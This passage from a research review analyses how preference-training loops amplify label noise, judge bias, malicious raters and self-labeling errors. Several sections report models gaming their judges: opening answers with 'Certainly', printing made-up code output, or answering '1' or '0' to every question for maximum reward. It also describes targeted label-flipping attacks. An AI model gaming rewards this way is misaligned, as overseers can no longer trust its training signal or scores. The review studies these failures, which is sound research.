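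Xu and colleagues instead changed the judge so that the policy could move freely. Their method repeatedly picks the answer that the reward model scores highest among 64 samples, then trains the reward model to lower its score relative to a typical answer, while still requiring it to fit the human preference data. This makes the reward model pessimistic about answers for which the data give little support. They then ran PPO on the ordinary and the pessimistic reward models, with and without a KL penalty:

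| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 nats | 7.2% | 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 nats | 40.8% | 114.0 nats |

Without the penalty, training against the ordinary reward model lowered the policy's win rate far below its initial 25.6%. Training against the pessimistic reward model without the penalty moved the policy 114 nats from the reference model, yet it won about as often as the best penalized policy. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward model made the result worse. Each policy came from one training run with a frozen reward model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the pessimistic reward model would stay reliable over several rounds.

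## Whether the errors are random or systematic

Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it as long as they affect fewer than half the labels, while systematic bias can reverse it. A training loop should therefore tolerate a lot of random noise but be vulnerable to small, consistent errors, and most of the evidence supports this. But training rarely uses labels as given. It usually selects winners from many candidates, and this selection can turn occasional mistakes into regular ones.

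### What random flips do to the fitted reward

Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap is the log-odds of the preference, so the earlier formula for flipped labels, $e + (1-2e)P$ for a true preference $P$ and a flip rate $e$, also gives the effect on the fitted reward. With one label in five flipped:

| True preference | Observed preference | True reward gap | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
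| 70% | 62% | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

If each label is flipped at random with probability $e$, the fitted gap between two responses, measured in log-odds, is smaller than the true gap. At $e = 0.2$, small gaps shrink to about $1-2e = 0.6$ of their true size, and a 90% preference loses about half its gap. The fitted gap cannot exceed 1.39, however strong the preference.

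Randomly flipping labels shrinks the reward gap between answers. Since the exact solution divides the reward by beta, this has much the same effect as raising beta. With a moving reference, it only slows training. For small gaps, five rounds with 20% of labels flipped have the same effect as three clean rounds. With a fixed reference, more rounds don't recover the lost improvement. In the running example, a judge that correctly favored the sound answer by 0.1 would cut the flaw from 10% of answers to 3.9%, but with 20% of its labels flipped it would stop at 5.7%. If the judge is biased, random flips shrink the bias by the same factor, so they also slow the compounding described earlier.

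All this assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a separate flip rate for each direction. Suppose 30% of the labels favoring the shorter answer flip, but only 10% of those favoring the longer one. Two equally good answers then look like a 60% preference for the longer one, a reward gap of 0.41 that more data would not remove. Errors can therefore produce a length bias even if they are independent of everything except which answer is longer.

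### Finite samples and memorized labels

The formula gives an average over infinitely many labels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, work out what happens with $N$ labels and a limited number of training steps. They prove that a model's error in ranking new pairs stays close to zero as long as

$$e \;\le\; \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

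where $\gamma$ measures how tightly the examples cluster inside the model. The theorem also requires the examples with opposite preferences to be well separated. When the data are less tidy, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2e)^2$, which means 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

Im and Li's experiments with Llama models follow the same pattern. Accuracy withstood more noise for a behavior whose positive and negative examples were far apart in the model's internal representation than for one whose examples were close together. Im and Li also cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences, are wrong. Their analysis covers only stored data, and they leave training in rounds as an open question.

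A simple calculation suggests that sampling error shifts a model less over repeated rounds than a consistent bias does. Suppose that each round has 1,000 pairs comparing a flawed answer with a sound one, and each label is a coin toss. The observed preference will typically differ from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, which at a beta of 0.1 moves the log-odds of the flaw by about 0.63, up or down. These errors add up only if the reference model is updated each round. They then follow a random walk, so nine rounds typically move the log-odds by about 1.9 in either direction. Over the same nine rounds, a consistent bias of 0.1 in the log-odds of the labels would move the log-odds of the flaw by 9, always toward the flaw.

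Flipped labels cancel out only if the model learns what many pairs have in common. A model that fits each pair separately also learns the flipped ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes this danger to standard DPO treating every label as true. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured the effect in a single run, training a small Qwen2.5 model for two passes over a stored dataset with some labels flipped. Against models trained on clean labels, it won 45.9% of comparisons when 10% of labels were flipped, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%. Even at 30%, the labels still favored the better answer by a wide margin.

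If the flip rate is known, a correction exists. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a loss that subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels, so that on average it equals the loss on clean ones:

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

As $e$ approaches one half, the correction's denominator magnifies sampling error, and the correction breaks down. A method built for random noise can also make results worse when the noise has a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), label flips that depended on length led a 2.8-billion-parameter model to prefer shorter answers. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped this way, a baseline that explicitly models noise did worse than plain DPO.

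### How much random noise a loop tolerates

The clearest evidence on noise during repeated training comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a judge marks each answer right or wrong by checking it against an answer key, running tests or using another model. Although this isn't preference optimization, the feedback loop is the same because the current model writes the answers and trains on the verdicts.

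Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share of wrong answers, $p$, changes during such training with GRPO:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = \Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{correct}) - \Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})$$

The learning rate $\eta$ and the spread of the verdicts, $\sigma$, are positive, so wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. As long as $J$ stays positive, more noise only slows their decline. If verdicts are flipped at rate $e$ in both directions, $J$ is $1-2e$, so the threshold is again an error rate of one half. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with artificially corrupted verdicts, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

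Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of such errors in *Checking the Checkers* and find that models do tolerate them, but not consistently. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, a Qwen2.5 model trained with verdicts reversed on 40% of questions improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean verdicts. In the same study, a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%, even though $J$ is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

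The training setup also matters. In experiments led by El Mansouri with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes, random flips lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi note that the theory guarantees full recovery only without a penalty. With a penalty, training settles at a level that depends on $J$, so longer training may not close the gap. The two-answer calculation above gives the same result for a fixed reference.

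### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Random errors occur at the same rate however the model changes, but systematic errors can become more frequent during training, even though the judge is frozen, because the model can learn to write whatever triggers them.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed the difference between random and systematic errors using sums of long decimal numbers, where a perfect judge is easy to build. With that judge, their models went from about 20% correct to about 90% in 500 steps. They then added one type of error at a time. Moderate random noise delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the judge also accepted near misses, it was accepting almost all of the models' wrong answers by about step 50, and accuracy stalled.

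In other runs, the judge accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it but kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, and its accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code followed by made-up output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared to 85.6% with the perfect judge.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer halves the range of wrong answers that pass, but it did more damage than accepting them on both sides, probably because it pushed the model steadily toward over- or underestimation. For the word triggers, the outcome depended more on how common the triggering behavior was at the start and whether it tended to occur with correct answers. Triggers that tended to occur with wrong answers led to collapse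 if they were common at the start, but faded during training if they were rare.

The fading is a little surprising, since an answer that is always accepted should have an advantage over one that is sometimes rejected. It may happen because this advantage shrinks as the model improves. When the model gets 20% of its answers right, an answer that is sure to be accepted scores 0.8 more on average than an ordinary one, but when it gets 90% right, the difference is 0.1. A rare trigger is therefore most useful when the model almost never writes it, and by the time the model might have come across it in training, the advantage is small.

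Wrongful rejections did less harm than wrongful acceptances. When a judge rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and another evaded the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both still learned the arithmetic, though later than usual.

Judges in ordinary use have exploitable errors as well. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that gave credit for phrases typical of the start of a solution. After training against it, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". They also report systematic errors that didn't grow. Incomplete unit tests for simple programs inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on separate tests, and the amount of wrong code that passed the incomplete tests stayed flat over 800 steps. The model apparently had no easy way to write more such code.

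Using several judges turns systematic errors into random ones less reliably than it might seem. In one result from the review, the errors of nine leading AI judges overlapped so much that together the judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

### How selection concentrates mistakes

So far, the judge's error rate has been an average over all answers. Training, however, uses the answers that the judge accepts, and among these the error rate can be far higher. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and the judge accepts every correct answer and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

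$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $f$ at 0.02, this share is 2% when the model solves the problem half the time, 15% when it solves it one time in ten, and 66% when it solves it one time in a hundred. An $f$ of 0.02 is optimistic for an AI judge. Gupta and Joshi report one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems.

Sampling more answers doesn't change the formula, but it changes which problems supply the training pairs. Take a collection in which half the problems are easy ($p = 0.5$) and half are hard ($p = 0.01$), and make one pair from each problem that produces both an accepted and a rejected answer:

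| | Easy problems that yield a pair | Hard problems that yield a pair | Winners that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 answers per problem | 50% | 6% | 9% |
| 16 answers per problem | 100% | 38% | 20% |
| 16 answers, once the model solves easy problems 99% of the time | 15% | 38% | 48% |

The last row matters most for training in rounds. As the model masters the easy problems, it stops producing rejected answers to them, so they drop out of the data. Nearly half the remaining winners are wrong, although neither the judge nor the model has become worse at anything.

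Such winners push the model in a consistent direction if the judge repeats its mistakes when it scores the same answer again. If its mistakes are instead random each time, a wrong answer that passes in one round will probably fail in the next, and the damage averages out. A frozen reward model or a fixed rule repeats its mistakes, so even errors that are random across answers can be systematic across rounds. A wrong answer that passes once becomes more likely, appears more often in the next round and passes again.

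Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, call the effect of larger samples "false positive amplification". They estimate the pass rate as $1/N$ for problems where the first accepted answer arrives on attempt $N$. With $f$ at 0.02, the formula gives a false share of 2% at $N = 2$ and 31% at $N = 16$. By $N = 50$, the estimated pass rate has fallen to $f$, so the formula counts every accepted answer as false. One success in 50 attempts is too little evidence for that conclusion, but Rao and colleagues also prove that the expected false share rises with every increase in $N$ when they average over the possible values of $p$. Both versions assume that $f$ is the same for every problem.

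Human experts tested the prediction by reexamining accepted answers to math problems. When the first accepted answer came on the second attempt, 28% of accepted answers were false positives, compared with 35% for problems needing three or four attempts and 49% for those needing five to eight. Two AI judges showed the same trend but found far fewer errors, with the stricter one's rate rising from 11.8% to 24.4%. The human figures don't fit a constant $f$. Taken at face value, they imply that about 22% of wrong answers passed on the easiest group and only about 7% to 11% on the hardest, so the increase is less steep than the theory would predict from the easy problems.

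Rao and colleagues then ran four rounds of DPO with different sample sizes. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on five math benchmarks ended at 21.7% with two answers per problem and 20.7% with 16. With 16, accuracy peaked at 21.5% after the first round and then fell. But a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters did better with more answers, 57.8% against 56.7%. And when all versions of the Llama model trained on the same number of pairs, accuracy was between 21.3% and 21.4% for all four sample sizes. Larger samples clearly bring in more false winners, but they lowered accuracy only slightly, and not in every case.

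A test with deliberate errors is harder to reconcile with the argument. For 20% of the problems, Rao and colleagues replaced the correct answer in the key with "0". With 16 attempts, the Llama model produced a matching wrong answer for 28.1% of samples in their measure of noise exploitation, compared with 4.3% for two attempts. The argument predicts that the larger sample should do worse, but the opposite happened:

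| Answers per problem | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| 16 | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% |

Rao and colleagues attribute the decline in the first row to a shortage of usable pairs. But the corruption reduced the number of pairs by only 12%, and the same setup with a clean key reached 21.7%, so a shortage probably isn't the whole explanation. The decline grew with every round, as it would if errors were compounding, but without figures for how often the model answered "0" in each round, it isn't clear which errors, if any, were compounding.

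Their own method samples two or three answers and, when the first two fail, has the model repair a failed attempt using the answer key. It discards any repair whose reasoning doesn't lead to the answer by itself. With the corrupted key, this method improved every round and ended at 20.4%.

Selection can also corrupt labels for the individual steps of a solution. A common method marks a step as correct if at least one of several continuations from it reaches the right final answer. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that a capable model often notices an earlier mistake and fixes it, so the wrong step is marked as correct. If the model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, at least one of eight continuations will succeed 57% of the time. If it recovers 30% of the time, that figure rises to 94%. The method therefore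 mislabels wrong steps more regularly as the model gets better at correcting itself. Xie and colleagues had another model identify continuations that succeeded by correcting the step being labeled, and counted them as failures. For one set of solutions, this raised the labels' F1 score, which balances missed and false detections, from 0.52 to 0.69.

### Repeated curation with honest raters

Many image datasets also form when users pick winners from a model's outputs. An image generator offers several versions, a user chooses one, and the chosen images end up in the next model's training data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyze this loop for raters who all share the same reward $r$ in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

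Each rater sees $K$ outputs and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, a version of Bradley-Terry for more than two options. The next model learns to reproduce the picks. When $K$ is very large, this gives

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

This is the moving-reference recursion with beta equal to 1, even though nobody computed a reward or penalized divergence. So $t$ rounds of curation are again equivalent to one round with a beta of $1/t$, as Ferbach and colleagues note. A small $K$ slows the process because no output can become more than $K$ times as likely in one round.

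They prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. The average reward keeps rising until all outputs earn $r_*$. The model therefore converges on the outputs that raters like best and loses the rest, including varied outputs that raters liked almost as much. This is desirable if $r$ is what people really want. If the raters share a bias, however, $r$ includes it, and the same proof shows that the model will converge on the outputs that the biased reward scores highest. In experiments with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Ferbach and colleagues found that curation amplified the biases of the reward.

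### When some raters are malicious

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add a fraction $\phi$ of malicious raters, who might work for a competitor. These raters choose according to a different reward, $\tilde r$. For large $K$, the update becomes a mixture:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right]$$

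Multiplying by $e^{r}$ and averaging shows how the true reward changes in one round:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] - \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] = (1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[e^{r},e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

The variance term, which comes from the honest raters, is never negative, but the covariance term can be. Wei and Zhang prove upper and lower bounds of this form for any $K$ and conclude that the true reward keeps rising whenever the two rewards are positively correlated. Raters who pick at random have a covariance of zero, so they only slow the loop down. When the covariance is negative, the guarantee no longer holds, but the true reward may still rise if there are enough honest raters.

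A case with two answers shows where the balance lies. Let honest raters weight the good answer 2 to 1 and malicious raters weight it 1 to 2. If $g$ is the good answer's current share, the update is

$$g_{\mathrm{new}} = g\left[\frac{2(1-\phi)}{1+g} + \frac{\phi}{2-g}\right]$$

The share stops changing at 0, at 1 and at $2-3\phi$. If $\phi$ is below one third, the good answer takes over completely. Between one third and two thirds, its share settles at $2-3\phi$, and above two thirds it disappears. The bounds that Wei and Zhang prove give exactly these thresholds: below one third they guarantee improvement, and above two thirds they guarantee decline. Starting from an even split:

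| Malicious raters | Good answers after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 20% | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| 40% | 63% | 70% | 80% |
| 60% | 37% | 30% | 20% |
| 80% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

When 40% of raters are malicious and raters choose from many outputs, most choices still favor the good answer, but the bad answer's share never falls below 20%. While the bad answer is rare, a malicious rater doubles its share and an honest one halves it, and doubling is the larger change. If raters compare only two outputs, as in DPO, a malicious rater raises a rare bad answer's share by a third and an honest one lowers it by the same amount. The threshold is then exactly one half, as it is for random flips, and no lasting mixture of good and bad answers forms. Choosing from more options gives a malicious minority more influence, just as it lets more false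 positives through.

Wei and Zhang tested the loop on CIFAR-10 with an invented preference order for the ten classes, from airplanes (a reward of 10) down to trucks (a reward of 1). In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 images, a reward model trained on preference labels selected 25,000 of them, and the generator trained on those. They compared clean labels with labels flipped in 20% of the pairs, chosen either at random or to make the learned reward disagree as much as possible with the true one.

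With clean labels, airplanes became steadily more common. With random flips, the generator still produced a reasonable share of the two favorite classes, although the average reward fluctuated and results varied a lot between runs. With targeted flips, the generator eventually produced mostly the three least preferred classes, and the average reward fell throughout. The images didn't get noticeably worse, so a check on image quality would have missed the problem.

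After a single round, the average reward was 6.36 with clean labels and between 5.47 and 5.65 with the targeted attacks. An equal mix of the ten classes would score 5.5, so one round of attacks did little more than cancel the improvement. Most of the decline came in later rounds, as attackers kept adapting their choices to the current model.

The targeted attack succeeded with 20% of pairs, but this figure can't be compared with the one-third threshold in the two-answer case. That threshold is for $\phi$, the share of raters whose choices go straight into the training data, while the experiment altered labels that first trained a reward model. A reward model generalizes from its training pairs, so a few well-chosen labels can affect its scores for many other images. The planted formatting bias described earlier worked in the same way and needed fewer than 1% of pairs.

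Wei and Zhang also tried mixing real images into each round's training data, a standard remedy for model collapse. This doesn't restore the theoretical guarantee, because their lower bound on the true reward still falls below the real data's reward when the covariance is negative. In the experiment, the generator's output moved closer to the real mix of classes, but not toward the classes that users preferred. Real images contain no information about which images people prefer, so they limit the drift, much as a fixed reference would, but don't correct the labels that cause it.

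## When the model labels its own answers

Honest raters can outvote malicious ones, but a model that labels its own answers is the only rater. If it has learned something false, it will tend to repeat the error in its answers and then rate those answers highly, so its labels are least reliable where its answers most need correcting. Its ratings can also rise without its answers improving, because self-assigned labels measure how well the model's outputs agree with each other. That agreement increases when the model gets better, but also when its outputs merely become more uniform.

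In the fixed-reference recursion given earlier, these are the loops with a large $g$, where the judge's bias grows along with the flaw.

### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. As *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, a model writes several answers to each prompt, then uses a second prompt to score them. The best and worst answers form a pair, DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model writes and scores the next answers.

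Wang and colleagues found that models with about 7 billion parameters were too weak to judge this way, and performance fell in the first round. They therefore replaced the scoring prompt with the reward implied by DPO, $\log \pi_t - \log \pi_0$, which is how much training so far has raised an answer's log-probability. (The labels in Roe and colleagues' preference loop imply the same reward.) In the first round, this reward reflects only fine-tuning on about 3,400 human-annotated examples, so it should be a fair guide to quality. After that, it also reflects the model's own earlier labels.

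The labeling step picks whichever winner makes the current DPO loss smallest, so the labels necessarily agree with the model. Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between labeling and training converges, because neither step can raise the loss. The proof applies to fixed answer pairs, but the training loop generates new ones every round. More importantly, a confidently wrong model can also have a low loss, because the loss measures only how well the model agrees with its own labels.

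### Forced choices between similar answers

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to pairs of answers that are about equally good. The labeling step must still pick a winner, and DPO then treats that nearly arbitrary choice as certain. If the choice is arbitrary, the next model may well choose differently, so disagreement between successive models can signal that the labels are unreliable.

CREAM turns this into a correction. In each round, the current model and the previous one both rank the same five answers to every prompt. Let $C$ be the share of answer pairs that they put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The loss then becomes

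$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

The loss is lowest when the model prefers the labeled winner with probability $C$, so becoming more certain than that does not reduce the loss further. In effect, the method assumes that a fraction $1-C$ of the labels are flipped.

The motivation concerns individual pairs, but the implementation uses a single $C$ for the entire round, so an obvious choice gets the same correction as a near tie. Wang and colleagues report an average $C$ of 0.39 for the first round, and at that value the loss favors the labeled loser, 61% to 39%. Some of the disagreement is built in, because the first round compares a ranking by $\log\pi_1 - \log\pi_0$ with a ranking by $\log\pi_0$, and the first score subtracts the second. They consider 0.39 acceptable, but their theoretical justification covers only values of $C$ from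 0.5 to 1.

Still, the method worked much better than plain self-rewarding. Wang and colleagues ran both on Llama-3 for five rounds of preference training and measured average accuracy on five tests of science knowledge, social reasoning and grade-school math:

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
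| CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

After its first round, the plain loop lost 0.3 points, then 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0. One would expect compounding to produce growing losses like these, but we can't tell from average accuracy which flaw was growing. There is also no equally long run with an outside judge to compare it with. In the two rounds that Wang and colleagues ran with an outside judge, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.1%, so some of the plain loop's decline may have nothing to do with self-labeling.

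The weaker Llama-2 deteriorated sooner, falling from 49.4% to 48.0% and then 40.1% in two rounds. It ended at 50.5% with CREAM and at 59.4% with the outside judge, which also had access to the correct answers for these tasks. Adding a penalty for changing the two answers' probabilities unequally, relative to the reference model, kept the plain loop at 48.1%, which prevented most of the decline but did not improve on the starting score.

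Part of CREAM's advantage may come from learning less from each label. Plain self-rewarding reached 80.7% on Llama-3 after two rounds, and 81.3% when the DPO loss was cut to a quarter of its weight. The higher score was still two points below CREAM's.

It isn't clear that a growing bias caused the plain loop's decline, as Wang and colleagues hypothesize. After its second round, the model ranked pairs the same way as its predecessor only 46% of the time. Models that shared a strong, steady bias should agree more often than that, so the labels look more like noise. CREAM's check is better suited to noise than to bias, because if two successive models both overrate long answers, they will agree, $C$ will be high, and the bias will go uncorrected.

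### Rewarding the most common answer

The model's labeling errors are hard to count when answers are open-ended. On math problems, researchers can count them easily by withholding the answer key during training and checking the labels against it afterward. A common self-generated reward for these problems is the majority vote. The model answers each question several times, and its most common final answer is treated as correct. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

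Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning instead of DPO, but the exact solution is the same. If each round starts from the latest model and uses it as the reference, the log-odds of the most common answer follow

$$L_{t+1} = L_t + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

This is the recursion for a frozen judge with a bias of 1. Under a theorem by He and colleagues, the most common answer's probability converges to 1, whether or not the answer is correct. They assume that the answer that wins the first vote keeps winning and that its probability rises at every step. A probability can rise at every step without converging to 1, so the theorem's geometric rate describes exact updates, and actual training may be much slower. In a similar theorem by Fu, Wang and colleagues on self-rewarding models, the model settles on one complete response, whereas with majority votes it keeps all its ways of reaching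 the winning answer, in their original proportions.

Self-labeling can improve a model a great deal even if the model is usually wrong, as long as the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. This requirement is weaker than the one defenders of self-labeling give, which is that the model is usually right.

Suppose a third of the questions are easy for the model, and it answers them correctly 60% of the time. On another third, it is right 30% of the time and no wrong answer appears more than 20% of the time. On the hardest third, it is right 10% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With beta at 1:

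| After round | Correct, all questions | Favorite wrong answer, hardest third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 40% |
| 1 | 47% | 64% |
| 2 | 57% | 83% |
| 3 | 63% | 93% |
| 5 | 66% | 99% |

Overall accuracy doubles while the wrong answer becomes dominant on the hardest third of the questions. The benchmark score alone would show steady progress.

The example also suggests a ceiling of 67%, the share of questions on which the correct answer starts out most common. Real models can exceed it. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, taking the most common of 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave 50.8% accuracy. After majority-vote training on those same problems, without the answer key, the model's individual answers averaged 68.1%. Some majorities must have changed from wrong to right, which the theorem assumes can't happen. The theorem treats each question separately, but a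 real model uses the same weights for all of them. Learning from one question therefore changes its answers to others, which probably explains the corrected majorities but can also make answers worse.

### Early gains followed by collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the majority vote over 32 of its own responses to each problem as the label. They did this separately with three sets of problems and tested the model on recent competition problems that it hadn't trained on. With each training set, the model's peak test accuracy was about twice its starting accuracy. With two of the sets, MATH and old AIME problems, it matched a model trained on the correct answers.

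The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with "1", surrounded by meaningless text, and received the maximum reward because its votes were unanimous.

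MATH only postponed the collapse, which came after more than two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found the same failure in science questions. Under majority voting, Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. They print two of its responses from step 846. One question asks for a sugar solution of a certain concentration, and the model's working correctly arrives at 68.4 grams. The other asks for the top speed of a wheel, and the working contains the correct formula. Both responses still give 0 as the final answer, because the model had learned to answer 0 to every question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already pointed out that a model that always answered 0 would win a majority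 vote even when 0 was wrong.

In those two responses, the model evidently could still solve the problem. The reward did not depend on the working, so training did not discourage it, and only the part of the response that the judge evaluated was damaged.

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with majority voting and four other self-generated rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of responses per problem and the KL penalty. The model eventually degraded under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable choices and kept training, it still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

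The model collapsed sooner with more votes per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and within 220 with 16, but lasted the full pass with 8 or fewer. A larger vote more reliably identifies the answer the model gives most often, which helps only if that answer is correct.

A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, but this is weaker evidence against using a reference model than it seems, because He and colleagues set beta to 0.005. For rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier bound allows the log-odds of an answer to rise by as much as $1/\beta$, which is 200 here and effectively no limit. For the bound to keep an answer's probability from rising from 20% to 50%, beta would have to be at least 0.72, and a penalty that strong would also block much of the early improvement.

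The other rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the complete response made responses too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards for low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. A fifth reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-word predictions are from treating every word as equally likely. It was among the most stable in this comparison, but Rahman and colleagues saw it collapse in every setting they tried. The type of failure therefore depends on what the reward favors, and the ranking of rewards may depend on the model and training setup.

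### Why one answer spreads to every question

Under the theorem by He and colleagues, the model's answers to each question should converge to the one it originally gave most often, so accuracy should level off and stay there. The theorem doesn't predict this collapse, in which the model answers "1" to everything, because "1" wasn't its most common answer to nearly all of the questions.

Shafayat and colleagues' explanation is that giving the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward, and at some point this may be easier to learn than solving the problems. Difficult problems probably make this shortcut easier to find. Suppose the model cannot solve a problem and guesses 0 a fifth of the time, while its other guesses scatter over 80 different numbers. With 32 responses, 0 will win nearly every such vote. If this happens on many hard problems, training will repeatedly reward answering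 0, and the model can then start answering 0 on problems it used to solve.

Several results fit this account. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model only on the easiest third of DAPO, it didn't collapse in three passes, and its accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained on the whole set with correct answers. This held even when they chose the easy problems by how often the model agreed with itself, which requires no answer key. On these problems, the votes soon became nearly unanimous, leaving little reward to gain from a shortcut.

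Small datasets were also safe, at least for a while. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Runs with 128 or fewer problems remained stable, but in those with 512 or more, the model began to give its own wrong answers high rewards. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model was only 0.057 nats from where it started. Its votes on each problem had presumably become unanimous before it found an answer that worked for all of them, and unanimous votes provide nothing more to learn from.

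Shafayat and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on compounding, using labels that stayed fixed during training. They had the original model vote once on every problem, stored the winning answers and trained on them throughout. These labels contained all of the original model's mistakes, yet training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as the version with fresh votes. Because the labels were fixed, changes in the model's answers couldn't shift them toward a shortcut. If the stored answers differ from problem to problem, a model that always says "1" gets almost no reward.

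So the collapse required both the initial errors and a judge that kept changing with the model. This supports the earlier distinction between a constant bias and one that grows with the flaw, although the runs were limited in length and a frozen wrong answer can still become more common on its own question.

### What predicts when the gains end

The early gains could have occurred even if most of the labels were wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the original model's most common answer was wrong and trained the model on them with majority votes as labels. After 100 steps, none of the labels matched the answer key, but accuracy on separate competition problems still rose. They cite a possible explanation from earlier research, that early gains come from learning the correct output format. A model can learn to finish its working and put an answer in the right place even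 if that answer is wrong.

Accuracy in the early steps is therefore a poor predictor of how long the gains will last. He and colleagues instead tracked the share of responses whose self-assigned reward matched the correct one. When every response agrees on a wrong answer, this share is zero, because all of them are rewarded and none should be. They define collapse as the point where the share falls below 1%, when almost every label is wrong and random labels would be more accurate.

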